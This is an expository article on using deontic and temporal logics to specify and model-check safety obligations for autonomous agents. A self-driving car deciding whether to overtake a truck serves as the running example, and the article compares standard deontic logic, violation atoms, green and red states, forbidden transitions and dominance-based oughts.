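# Deontic logic for specifying and checking safety constraints on autonomous agents

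## Temporal formulas, obligations and the crash example

Deontic logic deals with obligation, permission and prohibition. Temporal logic deals with what is always true, what eventually happens, and what holds until something else does. Engineers of autonomous systems such as self-driving cars use temporal logic to write safety requirements and check designs against them. With deontic logic added, they can also write that a car ought to avoid a crash without claiming that it will. This matters when a system can fail to do what it should, because someone then has to work out what went wrong and what the system should do next.

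Ernst Mally published a first symbolic system of deontic logic in 1926, but it was Georg Henrik von Wright's 1951 paper that launched the subject as an active field, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Deontic Logic*. Computer scientists later used deontic logic to write specifications. In *Temporal Reasoning over Deontic Specifications* (1991), Fiadeiro and Maibaum derived temporal properties of a system's normative behaviour from its permissions and obligations.

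### Transition systems and temporal operators

A transition system is a model of something that changes in steps. *Temporal Logics*, a university lecture by Vojnar, describes it as a directed graph whose nodes are the states of the system. Labels on each node record which basic statements are true there, and arrows lead from each state to the states that can come next. A path is an infinite sequence of states that follows the arrows, and it represents one complete course of events. If a system halts, the modeller gives its last state an arrow back to itself. A state whose only arrow leads back to itself is called absorbing.

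Four operators describe what happens along a path. Let the path be s0, s1, s2 and so on, and let p and q be formulas. The exact conditions, as lecture notes from UNSW give them, are these:

- X p ("next p") is true if p is true of the path that begins at s1.
- F p ("eventually p") is true if p is true of the path that begins at sk, for some k ≥ 0.
- G p ("always p") is true if p is true of the path that begins at sk, for every k ≥ 0.
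- p U q ("p until q") is true if q is true of the path that begins at sk, for some k ≥ 0, and p is true of the path that begins at sj for every earlier j.

Since k can be 0, the present is included. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic* attributes this convention to computer science; philosophers often leave the present moment out. G p is therefore equivalent to "p, and X G p", meaning that p holds now and always holds from the next step on. p U q is false if q never becomes true, however long p holds.

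G has an induction rule. If p holds now, and whenever p holds at one step it also holds at the next, then G p holds. Engineers often use this rule to prove that a system never goes wrong. They look for a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves.

Each of these formulas is true or false of a single path, but a model usually has many paths. In linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed for computer programs in 1977, the usual convention is that a model satisfies a formula if all its paths do. A richer logic, CTL*, adds "on all paths" and "on some path" to the language, so one formula can express both what must happen and what might.

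A safety property requires that something bad never happens. Its basic form is G p, and the encyclopedia's examples include traffic lights that never show green in both directions. A finite run can show a violation, because once both lights have been green, nothing later can undo it. A liveness property, with the basic form F p, requires that something good eventually happens. No finite run can refute F p, because the good thing may still happen. Many requirements combine safety and liveness. For example, "Whenever there is an alert, the alarm sounds until the system reaches a safe state" becomes G(alert → (alarm U safe)). A finite run shows a violation if the alarm stops before the system reaches a safe state. If the alarm is still sounding after an hour, the run doesn't show whether the system will ever reach one.

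### Car A, the truck and driver B

Car A is behind a slow truck on a two-lane road. It can stay there or overtake, and to overtake it has to use the oncoming lane. Driver B either comes the other way or does not. A chooses without knowing which, and neither controls what the other does. The model has four states: start, following (A has stayed behind the truck), passed (A has got ahead of it) and crash. From start, the next state depends on both drivers:

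| A's action | B comes | B does not come |
|---|---|---|
| stay | following | following |
| overtake | crash | passed |

The crash state is absorbing because nothing undoes a crash. The states *following* and *passed* are also absorbing, to keep the model small, so A chooses only once. If A could choose again at every step, staying now would not rule out overtaking and crashing later.

*A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2020) uses a slightly larger version of this scene. A car can stay behind a slower one or pull into the opposite lane and risk a head-on collision. If it pulls out, it then chooses whether to return to its lane.

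In the small model, "on all paths, G not-crash" is false at start, because one path leads to the crash, but "on some path, G not-crash" is true there. At following, the all-paths formula is true by induction, because not-crash holds in that state and the only step leads back to it. The formula F passed is true only on the path where A overtakes and the road is clear. By the LTL convention, the model satisfies neither G not-crash nor its negation, F crash, because some paths avoid the crash and one reaches it. A verifier who reports that the model "does not satisfy G not-crash" has therefore found only that a crash is possible.

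### Standard deontic logic

None of these formulas contains an "ought". The best-known logic that supplies one is standard deontic logic (SDL), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) presents as the field's point of reference. SDL has one basic operator, O, read as "it ought to be that", and defines the other notions from it. Permission, P p, is short for "not O not-p", so p is permitted if its opposite is not obligatory. Prohibition of p is O not-p. Any statement is then obligatory, forbidden or, if it is neither, optional.

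To ordinary propositional logic SDL adds two axioms and a rule:

- O(p → q) → (O p → O q). If an implication ought to hold, and its first part ought to hold, then so ought its second part.
- O p → not O not-p. Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.
- If p is a theorem, so is O p. Logical truths count as obligatory, which few people would defend as a claim about duty but which keeps the mathematics simple.

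A possible world is a complete way things could go, and its ideal alternatives are the worlds that are acceptable from its standpoint. *The Role of Deontic Logic in the Specification of Information Systems*, by Meyer, Wieringa and Dignum, calls these "perfect alternatives". The obligation O p is true at a world if p holds in all of its ideal alternatives, and the permission P p is true if p holds in at least one.

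SDL requires only that the assignment give every world at least one ideal alternative. The second axiom follows from this condition. If O p and O not-p were both true at some world, p and not-p would both hold in every ideal alternative of that world. Since there is at least one such alternative, it would contain a contradiction. SDL therefore rules out conflicts of duty, a result many philosophers reject. It also has other consequences that conflict with ordinary speech. The most serious concern duties that arise once someone has broken another duty.

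In the car example, there can be four worlds, one for each combination of what A and B do. If the three worlds without a crash are the ideal alternatives for every world, then O G not-crash is true in all four, including the one where A crashes. But in one of the three ideal worlds A overtakes and avoids a crash by luck, so it is not true that A ought to stay, and overtaking is permitted under SDL's definition. If only the two worlds in which A stays are ideal, O G not-crash is still true, but overtaking is forbidden.

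Both assignments satisfy every axiom of SDL. The generous one judges A by the outcome, and the strict one by the risk A took when it could not know whether B was coming. A designer who writes only O G not-crash has not chosen between them. SDL's O also doesn't specify an agent, so "it ought to be that there is no crash" places no more duty on A than on B. The formula O_A G not-crash assigns the duty to A, meaning that A ought to ensure that there is never a crash.

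### Will, can, sees to it, ought

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, distinguish four statements about a car, no two of which are equivalent. "The car will change lanes" can be true even if the car had no part in the change, for example if it slides on a slippery patch. "The car can change lanes" means that it has the ability, which it may never use. "The car sees to it that it changes lanes" means that the car ensures the change. "The car ought to change lanes" can be true even if the car stays where it is.

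The same holds for crashes. "A never crashes" is the temporal formula G not-crash, which is true or false of the actual course of events. "A can avoid crashing" means that some action available to A would guarantee G not-crash. In the model, staying is such an action. "A sees to it that it does not crash" means that the action A actually takes guarantees G not-crash, so no course of events that the action leaves open contains a crash. "A ought never to crash" is O_A G not-crash. If that obligation is in force at start, the four statements are evaluated as follows.

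| What happens | A never crashes | A can avoid crashing | A sees to it that it does not crash | A ought never to crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stays, whatever B does | true | true | true | true |
| A overtakes, B does not come | true | true | false | true |
| A overtakes, B comes | false | true | false | true |

Temporal logic alone misses the case in the middle row. A has not crashed, but only because B stayed away, and a log of the trip would show nothing wrong.

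"Can" needs some care, because "on some path, G not-crash" is weaker than the ability in the table. For example, A may already be level with the truck, boxed in and unable to brake, so that only B's arrival decides the outcome. The path formula is still true because some path is free of crashes, but A lacks the ability because none of its actions guarantees such a path. Whether A still has an obligation in that position is a separate question, and logics of agency differ from plain SDL partly in the answers they allow.

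### Why an obligation is not a necessity

O behaves so much like "necessarily" that people have long been tempted to use one for the other. "Possible" means "not necessarily false", just as "permitted" means "not obligatorily false". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, writers in the Islamic world had noticed such analogies by the tenth century, and writers in Europe before the fourteenth. An engineer who already works with G and "on all paths" might hope to use one of these in place of O.

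The analogy fails for the principle that whatever is necessary is true. The principle holds in temporal logic, where G p implies p because G includes the present, and whatever holds on all paths holds on the actual path. For obligation, the principle becomes O p → p, meaning that whatever ought to be so is so. A companion principle, that whatever is true is possible, becomes the claim that whatever happens is permitted. Both deontic versions are false, because agents violate their obligations and forbidden things happen.

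The damage goes beyond one false principle. Suppose that A had a duty never to crash and has crashed, and read O as necessity:

1. O G not-crash. This is the duty.
2. not G not-crash. This is the crash.
3. O G not-crash → G not-crash. Necessity implies truth.
4. G not-crash, from lines 1 and 3.
5. G not-crash or q, from line 4, where q is any statement at all.
6. q, from lines 2 and 5.

After a violation, the logic proves every q, including both "A ought to stop and call for help" and "A ought to drive off". An engineer therefore can't use it to work out what the car ought to do then, which is what she wanted it for.

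SDL avoids this because a world need not be among its own ideal alternatives. In a model with two worlds, w and v, the car crashes in w but not in v, and v is the only ideal alternative of both. At w, G not-crash is false, but O G not-crash is true because G not-crash holds at v. Lines 1 and 2 are therefore both true, line 3 is false, and nothing absurd follows.

This argument against temporal logic applies only to constraints that a system can violate and still keep working. In ordinary verification, engineers check a model against G not-crash and treat a failed check as a fault in the design. They use the formula as a norm without asserting it as a fact, so no contradiction arises even though the formula contains no "ought". This works well for properties that a system must never lack, which Meyer and colleagues call hard constraints. They contrast these with soft constraints, which can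 fail while the system goes on working. Their example is a library database with the rule that borrowers return books within three weeks. Some borrowers will return books late, and the database has to record who they are, so it can't treat a late book as an impossible state. For soft constraints, the "ought" has to be in the formula because the formula appears alongside facts that may contradict it.

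The argument also doesn't exclude every definition of obligation in terms of necessity. Alan Ross Anderson and Stig Kanger independently found one. In Kanger's version, a new basic statement, d, means that all normative demands are met, and O p abbreviates "necessarily, if d then p". A crash then implies that d is false, and no contradiction arises. But d contains all the normative content, and somebody has to specify in which states or courses of events it holds. So Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's 2020 claim that temporal logics are not appropriate "on their own" for reasoning about norms is sound, as long as the qualification "on their own" is kept.

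### Having an obligation, meeting it, and having the right one

Three questions about car A are easy to confuse: whether it has the obligation never to crash, whether it meets that obligation, and whether that is the obligation it should have.

Whether A has the obligation depends on the actions open to it and on which outcomes count as ideal, not on what A goes on to do, so the last column of the table above never changes. The model-checking program that Shea-Blymyer and Abbas describe in their 2021 paper checks only whether an agent has a given obligation, and they explicitly say that having an obligation is not the same as meeting it. A positive result therefore does not prove that the car is safe, because the program can return "yes" for a car that is about to pull out in front of B.

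Checking whether A meets its obligation requires examining either the rule by which A chooses or its behavior on the road. If the rule always selects "stay", deleting the other action from the model leaves a smaller model in which G not-crash holds on all paths, which an ordinary temporal check confirms. Records of actual trips are weaker evidence. If A overtakes and is lucky, the record shows no crash. A has then met its duty if the duty was only that there be no crash, but has violated it if A ought to *ensure* that there is none. Conversely, in a model that ranked outcomes by travel time alone, A would have no duty to avoid crashes but might still stay behind the truck every time.

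A calculation inside the model cannot settle whether the obligation is the right one. In their 2020 paper, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas assign that task to a system designer, while a control engineer builds a controller that meets the obligations. They see no point in building a controller that meets the wrong ones. Even the duty never to crash can be inadequate, since A can fulfil it by staying behind the truck forever. The company Mobileye faced a similar problem when it wrote Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for self-driving cars. "Drive carefully" could mean that a car changes lanes only when the gap is so large that no other driver has to react. Mobileye called that reading valid "but not useful", since a car that followed it would block traffic. In their 2021 paper, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas derive from this remark an explicit rule that a car need not wait forever for a perfect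 gap.

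## Marking which behaviour is allowed

A designer can give car A its obligations directly, by marking which behaviour in the model breaks a rule, instead of deriving them from the value of outcomes. With direct marks, she still has to decide for herself that a car ought never to crash. But once she has written a traffic rule to prevent crashes, a program can check whether cars that obey it might still crash.

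### The violation atom

Anderson defines obligation using one extra basic statement, V, which is true wherever a violation has occurred. O p means "necessarily, if p fails, V is true". Kanger's d is not-V, so the two definitions are equivalent. As in SDL, duties never conflict, provided that V is avoidable. If O p and O not-p were both true, V would hold wherever p fails and wherever p holds, which is everywhere.

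Reading "necessarily" as "in every state that the system can reach from here" gives a temporal formula. "It ought to be that there is no crash" becomes "on all paths, G(crash → V)". This formula no longer contains O, so any ordinary model checker, a program that searches a model's behaviours to decide whether a formula holds, can evaluate it. The designer can also apply the idea to whole trips with the formula "on all paths, F crash → F V", which is true if every trip with a crash also contains a violation. In this version, V can mark the moment when A pulls out, and the crash state can stay unmarked.

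If the single atom V marks an absorbing crash state, V is always true once that state is reached, so "on all paths, G(not-p → V)" is true for every p. A therefore ought to call for help and also ought not to. These conflicting obligations don't contradict the facts, but they are no more useful to an engineer than the collapse that follows from reading O as necessity. Fixing the problem requires more structure than V provides.

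Facts that nobody can change become obligations too. If the truck is slow in every state of the model, it ought to be slow, because there is no state in which "the truck is slow" and V are both false.

The atom V also doesn't identify which agent is at fault. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas object to this approach. They want a logic's operators and inference rules to express ability, agency and obligation, without a new atom for every new concept and situation. Their objection is strongest for agency, because G(crash → V) doesn't distinguish a car that ensured its own safety from one that was lucky. Their objection to the number of atoms is weaker, because one atom per agent already covers many cases.

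Rong and Ding (2025), in *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems*, cite work by Lorini that adds violation atoms to a logic of "seeing to it that" (STIT). Their own logic instead marks at least one of an agent's possible actions as allowed at each stage, and the agent ought to take an allowed one.

### States in which an agent functions correctly

*Deontic Interpreted Systems* (Lomuscio and Sergot, 2003) marks allowed behaviour separately for each agent. It builds on interpreted systems, a standard model of distributed computing. Each agent has a set of local states, and its current local state holds all the information the agent has. A global state consists of one local state for every agent and a state of the environment, which includes things like messages in transit. Lomuscio and Sergot divide each agent's local states into green ones, which its specification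 allows, and red ones, which it doesn't.

O_A p is true if p holds in every global state where A's local state is green. Lomuscio and Sergot point out that this is Anderson's reduction with not-V replaced by a separate constant for each agent, "A is in a green state".

O_A p means only that p holds whenever A is functioning correctly. Reading it as "it is obligatory for A that p" is misleading, because A may have had no part in bringing p about. O_A p also has the same truth value in every state, because the set of green states doesn't depend on the system's current state. It therefore suits a fixed specification better than a duty that applies only some of the time.

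Each operator obeys the axioms of SDL, so an agent's specification can't conflict with itself, but it can conflict with another agent's. For example, O_A p and O_B not-p are both true if p is true whenever A functions correctly and false whenever B functions correctly. A and B then never function correctly at the same time.

The designer also has to decide when the system as a whole counts as correct. Lomuscio and Sergot suggest that it could be correct when the environment is green, when at least one agent is, or when all of them are. One green agent may be enough in a system with redundant parts. They recommend the strictest version for safety-critical systems, but if the specifications conflict, no state would be correct under that version.

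In an interpreted system, K_A p, "A knows that p", is true if p holds in every global state in which A's local state is the same as it is now. Lomuscio and Sergot add an operator for what A knows *on the assumption that B is functioning correctly*. Its definition is the same, except that it excludes the global states in which B is red.

Suppose A approaches a blind bend at dusk. It can't see round the bend, but it would see B's headlights if they were on. A sees no lights, so either the oncoming lane is empty or B is coming with its lights off. A therefore doesn't know that the lane is empty, but if driving unlit is a red state for B, A knows it on the assumption that B is functioning correctly. This kind of knowledge can be false, since B may be unlit.

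Lomuscio and Sergot apply the operator to the bit transmission problem, a textbook case in distributed computing. A sender has to get one bit to a receiver over a channel that may lose messages. The sender keeps sending the bit until it gets an acknowledgement. The receiver stays silent until the bit arrives and then sends acknowledgements forever. If both follow this protocol, a sender that has an acknowledgement knows that the receiver knows the bit.

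This guarantee still holds if the receiver sometimes fails to acknowledge a bit that it has, because any acknowledgement that does arrive is genuine. It fails if the receiver may send an acknowledgement before it has the bit. In that case, the sender knows that the receiver knows the bit only on the assumption that the receiver is functioning correctly. Lomuscio and Sergot also try adding a controller that blocks false acknowledgements. The sender's knowledge then depends on the controller functioning correctly instead of the receiver.

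### Checking with binary decision diagrams

The 2003 framework leaves out time. In *Automatic verification of deontic interpreted systems by model checking via OBDD's*, Raimondi and Lomuscio (2004) added temporal operators and wrote a program to check the formulas.

The main difficulty in model checking is the number of states, which grows exponentially with the number of variables in the description. Raimondi and Lomuscio number the local states and actions in binary, so that a row of true-or-false variables represents each global state. A set of states is then a Boolean function that is true for the rows in the set. A binary decision diagram stores this function as a tree that branches on one variable after another, with duplicate branches merged and unnecessary ones removed. *MCMAS* (Lomuscio, Qu and Raimondi, 2015) illustrates the method with a tree that shrinks from 15 nodes to 5, and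 for larger functions the reduction can be several orders of magnitude.

The algorithm computes the set of states in which each part of a formula holds, starting with the smallest parts. For O_A p, it checks whether A is green in any state where p is false. If so, O_A p is false everywhere, and otherwise it is true everywhere. The model satisfies a formula if the formula holds in every reachable state.

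Raimondi and Lomuscio ran the program on the bit transmission problem with both faulty receivers, and it returned the answers given above. The agents' local states and actions combine in about 2,000 ways. Including the relations between states, they put the size of the model at about four million. The program used about 1,000 diagram nodes and 4.5 megabytes of memory, and took 0.05 seconds per formula on a 1.2 GHz computer. A model of a real vehicle would have far more than 2,000 combinations, so this test shows that the method works but not how far it scales.

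The evidence on scale is better for MCMAS, a tool that grew out of this work. *MCMAS* (Lomuscio, Qu and Raimondi, 2009) describes a complete rebuild that was several orders of magnitude faster than the first prototype. The user writes a short program for each agent, listing its variables and actions, the actions available in each local state, and how its local state changes. An optional section called RedStates takes any Boolean condition on the agent's variables and colours the matching states red.

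The developers measured its speed on the dining cryptographers, a protocol that lets a group of diners find out whether one of them paid for dinner without learning which one. With 10 diners, the model has 33,792 reachable states, and a check took one second. With 18, it has about 15 million reachable states out of about 8 × 10^19 conceivable ones, and a check took 49 minutes and used 223 megabytes. The formulas were about knowledge and did not contain O, but checking O should not be much slower, because once the program has the reachable states, it needs only the simple search described above.

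Theory supports that estimate. Checking formulas that combine temporal, knowledge and O operators against a compact program is PSPACE-complete, as it is for purely temporal formulas of the same kind, so the deontic operator does not raise the worst-case complexity. In *Bounded Model Checking for Deontic Interpreted Systems*, Woźna, Lomuscio and Penczek (2004) offer another method for the same models, bounded model checking, which examines paths only up to a chosen length.

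The specification language in the 2015 account of MCMAS has no O operator, although the tool's page at Imperial College London still lists "notions pertaining to correct behaviour" among the things it can check. Users can instead use the reduction and write "on all paths, G(A is green → p)", which gives the same answer as O_A p when evaluated at the initial states.

### Forbidden steps

Marking states is not always natural. A may be allowed to be ahead of the truck but have got there in a way that is wrong. Raimondi and Lomuscio handle such cases by giving the receiver extra red states that record a past fault. A designer can also mark the step that led to the state.

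*Robust normative systems and a logic of norm compliance* (Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2009) uses transition systems in which exactly one agent causes each transition. A normative system is a set of forbidden transitions. It must leave at least one permitted transition from every state, so that an agent can always obey. To test whether a normative system achieves an objective, a program deletes the forbidden transitions and checks whether the objective holds in the remaining model. If it does, the normative system is *effective* for that objective.

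Normative temporal logic, which Ågotnes, van der Hoek, Wooldridge and others developed from the same idea, uses O and P in place of "on all paths" and "on some path". Both operators range only over compliant paths, those that use no forbidden transition. O G not-crash is true if no compliant path ever reaches a crash. P F passed is true if some compliant path gets A ahead of the truck. The forbidden transitions are deleted only for the calculation. They remain in the full model, where A can still take them.

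Such checks are fast for CTL, the part of CTL* in which every temporal operator comes with its own "on all paths" or "on some path". Model checking takes polynomial time, and deleting transitions adds almost no time. This is consistent with the PSPACE result for MCMAS because input size is measured differently in the two cases. Ågotnes and colleagues count the states and transitions of a graph written out in full, whereas an MCMAS program is a compact description that can generate a graph exponentially larger than its text.

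### The blind bend

The rule for car A is that it must not overtake when B is in view. Testing this rule requires the model to separate what is on the road from what A can see. The system now moves from start to one of four situations, and then A chooses.

| Situation | What A sees | If A stays | If A overtakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| straight road, no B | an empty lane | following | passed |
| straight road, B coming | B | following | crash |
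| bend, no B | only the bend | following | passed |
| bend, B coming | only the bend | following | crash |

Suppose first that the designer considers only straight roads, so her model has just the first two rows. The rule forbids one transition, overtaking when B is coming. Every compliant path ends in *following* or *passed*, so O G not-crash is true and the rule appears adequate.

With the bend included, the check fails. The path from start to "bend, B coming" and on to crash contains no forbidden transition, because B was not in view when A pulled out. O G not-crash is therefore false, and a model checker can print this path as a counterexample. A has crashed without breaking any rule, so the rule itself needs changing. The earlier result was correct for a model without bends, and further checking of that model would not have revealed the problem.

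It is a mistake to repair this by marking the crash itself as forbidden, by forbidding every transition into it from another state. O G not-crash is then true with or without the bend, but only because a path that enters the crash state no longer counts as compliant. The other kinds of mark allow the same mistake. If V is true at the crash state by definition, then G(crash → V) is also true by definition, and if the crash state is red for A, O_A not-crash follows. In each case the formula only restates the mark and gives no information about the rule.

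Marking the crash also gives A a rule that it can't follow. In this model, the rule forbids overtaking in the second and fourth rows but allows it in the third, and A can't tell the third row from the fourth because it sees only the bend. Rong and Ding's logic excludes a related kind of rule, one under which an agent's allowed actions differ between courses of events that have been identical so far, because the agent can't tell them apart. Their condition covers a future that is still open, but B's presence round the bend is a hidden fact about the present. To cover such facts too, the designer can use the knowledge operator to require that whenever overtaking is forbidden, A knows that it is. The crash mark fails this test in the fourth row because A doesn't know that overtaking is forbidden there.

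A better rule allows A to overtake only when it sees an empty lane. This forbids overtaking in the last three rows, and A can always tell whether the rule applies. O G not-crash is true, and this time the result is informative because the rule doesn't mention crashes. P F passed is also true at start because of the first row, so the rule doesn't keep A behind the truck on every road.

There are still good reasons to mark a crash. Lomuscio and Sergot give a local system crash as an example of a red state. This is harmless in their setting because they then ask what else holds when an agent functions correctly, such as what the sender knows. Marking a crash is a problem only when the mark and the objective are the same.

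The designer could run the test of the original rule in MCMAS, where A can observe some of the environment's variables but not others. A would observe "B is in view" but not "B is coming". O_A ranges over all reachable green states, including those that A reached by breaking the rule. If A overtook in full view of B and crashed, and its state after the crash were green, the crash would count against a rule that A had disobeyed. To prevent this, the designer would need a variable that becomes true when A breaks the rule and stays true from then on. Forbidden transitions avoid the problem because the reduced model leaves out states that A can reach only by disobedience.

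Finding a good rule is harder than checking one. Galimullin, Grosinger and Mittelmann (2026), in *I Would If I Could*, study a logic in which a formula can take an action away from an agent in every state that meets a condition. In their example, two robots carry an oxygen tank to a patient and must not take it onto a warm balcony first. They give one robot an extra action, which opens a direct route. Until the tank has arrived, they also take away the other robot's action that leads to the balcony. Checking whether such a change achieves its purpose takes polynomial time. Deciding whether any change within a given size would achieve it is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

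### Who has to comply

All these checks assume that everyone subject to the rule obeys it. Ågotnes and colleagues ask what happens when some agents don't, whether because a message was lost, disobeying benefits them, or a virus has taken over a machine. They call a group of agents *sufficient* if the objective holds whenever the whole group complies, whatever the others do. A group is *necessary* if the objective never holds unless every member complies.

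In their main example four people, a, b, c and d, share one printer, two scanners and three PCs, and they act in turn.

| Person | Needs |
|---|---|
| a | printer and PC |
| b | printer and scanner |
| c | scanner and PC |
| d | scanner |

The rule is that anyone who holds everything they need must release it at their next turn. The objective is that each person will always eventually have what they need again. Compliance by both a and b is necessary, because either of them could keep the only printer forever. It is not sufficient, because c and d could each keep a scanner and leave b without one. Compliance by a, b and either c or d is sufficient.

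Ågotnes and colleagues also define a rule's *resilience* as the largest number of agents that can defect, whoever they are, without making the rule fail. Here the resilience is 0, because the rule fails if *a* alone defects. If *a* leaves, the rule works as long as any two of the other three agents comply, so its resilience rises to 1.

For an objective about all paths, such as G not-crash (never crash), a program can test whether a group is sufficient by deleting only that group's forbidden transitions and checking the objective once. If more agents comply, more transitions disappear, which can't introduce a crash. For G not-crash, this test takes polynomial time. A single check can fail for objectives that require only that some path exist. For example, "A can get past the truck" may be true when only A obeys the rules and false when B does too, if B's compliance removes the last way past.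 In general, a program may have to try every larger group, and testing sufficiency is co-NP-complete. Finding a rule for which a given group is sufficient belongs to a class that computer scientists believe to be harder still.

Necessity is also easy to test for such a duty. If never crashing is possible without B's compliance, it is possible when everyone except B complies, so checking that one additional case is enough.

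These tests distinguish between two sets of rules that both prevent crashes when everyone obeys. In the example of the bend at dusk, we assume that A can see B on a straight road whether or not B's lights are on. Under the first set, B must drive with its lights on and A must not overtake when it sees B or B's lights. If B drives unlit, A may pull out at the bend and hit it, so B's compliance is necessary. Under the second, A overtakes only when it sees an empty lane, so A's compliance alone is sufficient. Resilience doesn't distinguish between them, because A can cause a crash by disobeying in both cases, which makes it 0. The useful test for a manufacturer that controls A but not B is whether A's compliance alone is sufficient.

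The second rule also has a drawback. If the truck breaks down at the bend, a compliant A waits behind it until it moves, and drivers who lose patience will go round. *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a system should sort disobedience by type. The system would penalise some disobedience and also log it as a sign that the rule may need reform. Trolls would also be penalised, but their disobedience would not influence the rules.

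## Deriving obligations from the value of outcomes

A designer can assign a value to each course of events and derive the agent's obligations from those values, instead of marking behaviour as forbidden. John Horty set out a logic for this in *Agency and Deontic Logic* (2001). In outline, an agent ought to ensure whatever all of its best actions guarantee. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas apply the logic to self-driving cars under the name Dominance Act Utilitarianism (DAU).

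### Moments, histories and actions

In DAU, time is a tree of moments. Each moment has a single past but may have several futures. A history is one complete path through the tree, and the histories that pass through a moment are the futures still open there. The truth of a formula depends on both a moment and a history.

An action is the set of histories that remain possible once the agent has taken it. In the car example, four histories pass through the moment of choice, one for each combination of what A and B do. "Stay" consists of the two histories in which A stays, and "overtake" consists of the other two. A chooses one of these sets, and B's choice determines which history in it occurs.

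*A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2019) lists the conditions that actions must meet. An agent's actions at a moment divide the histories still open at that moment into sets that do not overlap. If two histories are still together at the next moment, no action taken now can keep one and exclude the other. Every action of one agent must also be compatible with every action of the others, a condition called the independence of agents. This restricts how a modeller may describe actions. For example, "A takes the last parking space" and "B takes the last parking space" cannot both be available at the same moment, because they cannot happen together, but the modeller can use "A heads for the space" and "B heads for the space" instead.

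### Seeing to it that

An agent sees to it that p if p is true on every history in the action it takes, so a car that overtakes safely only by luck does not see to its own safety. An agent can ensure p if it sees to it that p on some open history.

By this definition, every agent sees to whatever is inevitable. If the truck is slow on all open histories, A sees to it that the truck is slow. The deliberate variant excludes such cases by requiring both that A's action guarantees p and that p is false on at least one open history. By staying behind the truck, a car deliberately avoids a crash if overtaking could have led to one, but not if the oncoming lane is closed to traffic and no crash is possible.

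The deliberate variant also gives a definition of refraining. An agent refrains from p if it deliberately sees to it that it does not deliberately see to it that p. In other words, the agent could have taken an action that ensured p but took one that does not. Refraining from refraining from p is equivalent to deliberately seeing to it that p.

### The dominance ought

The route from values to duties has five steps:

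1. A value function assigns a number to every history. All agents share it, which Shea-Blymyer and Abbas call a simplifying assumption in their 2020 paper.
2. One set of histories is at least as good as another if every history in it has at least the value of every history in the other.
3. Each combination of the other agents' choices is a circumstance that A cannot control. One of A's actions is at least as good as another if it is at least as good in every circumstance, comparing only the histories that belong to that circumstance.
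4. One action dominates another if it is at least as good and the reverse is not true. A's optimal actions are those that no other action dominates.
5. O_A p is true if every optimal action guarantees p.

An optimal action always exists when there are finitely many actions, but may not when there are infinitely many. For example, if A can choose any following distance and a longer one is always better, every action has a better alternative. Step 5 would then make every p obligatory, since no optimal action fails to guarantee it. Horty's more general definition avoids this, and *A Neutral Temporal Deontic STIT Logic* (van Berkel and Lyon, 2019) adapts it to its own models. For p to be obligatory under Horty's definition, each action that does not guarantee p must be dominated by one that does, and every action at least as good as that dominating action must also guarantee p.

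Since A has an optimal action, it can ensure whatever it ought to ensure. The car boxed in beside the truck therefore has no duty never to crash, because none of its actions guarantees that it won't. Duties of different agents also cannot conflict, although they can in Lomuscio and Sergot's framework of green and red states. If O_A p and O_B not-p were both true, A and B could each take an optimal action. Because their choices are independent, some history would contain both actions, and p would be both true and false on that history.

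### Staying or overtaking

Suppose that the designer cares about both safety and speed and gives the four histories these values:

| A's action | B comes | B does not come |
|---|---|---|
| stay | 4 | 5 |
| overtake | 0 (crash) | 8 |

Staying is better if B comes and overtaking is better otherwise, so neither action dominates and both are optimal. Overtaking does not guarantee G not-crash, so O_A G not-crash is false. The two optimal actions together contain every open history, so A's only obligations at this moment are to ensure what is inevitable.

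The designer might naturally respond by giving the crash a lower value. The next table shows the results of changing the two values for overtaking while keeping those for staying the same.

| Value of a crash | Value of a successful overtake | Optimal actions | O_A G not-crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | both | false |
| −1000 | 8 | both | false |
| −1000 | 5.1 | both | false |
| 0 | 5 | stay | true |
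| 0 | 3 | stay | true |

Valuing a crash at minus 1000 makes no difference, because staying behind the truck was already better in that circumstance and the size of the gap does not count. Staying becomes obligatory only when a successful overtake is worth no more than waiting, because staying then dominates. The likelihood of B's arrival does not count either, so the result is the same on a deserted road and a busy one. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) instead uses a successor to DAU that compares actions by expected value.

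A value function that mixes safety with speed is therefore a poor source of safety duties under dominance, however heavily it penalises crashes. A function that measures only safety does better. If a crash is worth 0 and each of the other histories is worth 1, staying is better than overtaking when B comes and equally good when B does not, so staying dominates and A ought to stay. Here DAU improves on standard deontic logic, in which A was permitted to overtake because the three crash-free outcomes were treated as equally ideal.

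Even so, A has a duty to stay only if staying carries no risk. Suppose a van behind A might hit it while it waits. Staying then leads to a crash in a circumstance where overtaking does not, so neither action dominates. A therefore has no duty to stay, even if the van is a thousand times less likely to hit it than B is to come. Most actions on a real road carry some risk of this kind.

Extra detail in a model can have the same effect. In the last row of the table, a successful overtake is worth 3. Suppose that when B does not come, staying can be worth either 5 or 2, depending on a traffic light further on. Staying is then no longer at least as good as overtaking in that circumstance, because 2 is less than 3, so the obligation disappears.

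In their lane-change example, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas assign a higher value to every history in which the car keeps to its lane than to any in which it pulls out, on the grounds that keeping to the lane eliminates the risk of a collision. The duty not to change lanes follows from these values. But the value of a successful overtake then reflects the risk the car took rather than how the trip turned out, so the designer has already decided that the car should not overtake and has built that decision into the values.

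### Permission and conditional duties

In DAU, P_A p is again short for "not O_A not-p". It is true if at least one optimal action leaves open a history on which p is true. This is weaker than Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's reading, that A can ensure p without violating any obligation. With the original values, for example, overtaking is optimal and leaves a crash open, so P_A F crash is true, although A has no action that ensures a crash. A designer therefore cannot infer from a permission in a model that the agent is able to ensure what is permitted.

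A conditional ought, O_A(p / q), expresses what A ought to ensure given that q. Its definition follows the steps above, but considers only actions with at least one history on which q is true and compares them only on such histories. With the original values, staying is the only optimal action given that B comes, so O_A(G not-crash / B comes) is true. Given that B does not come, A ought to overtake.

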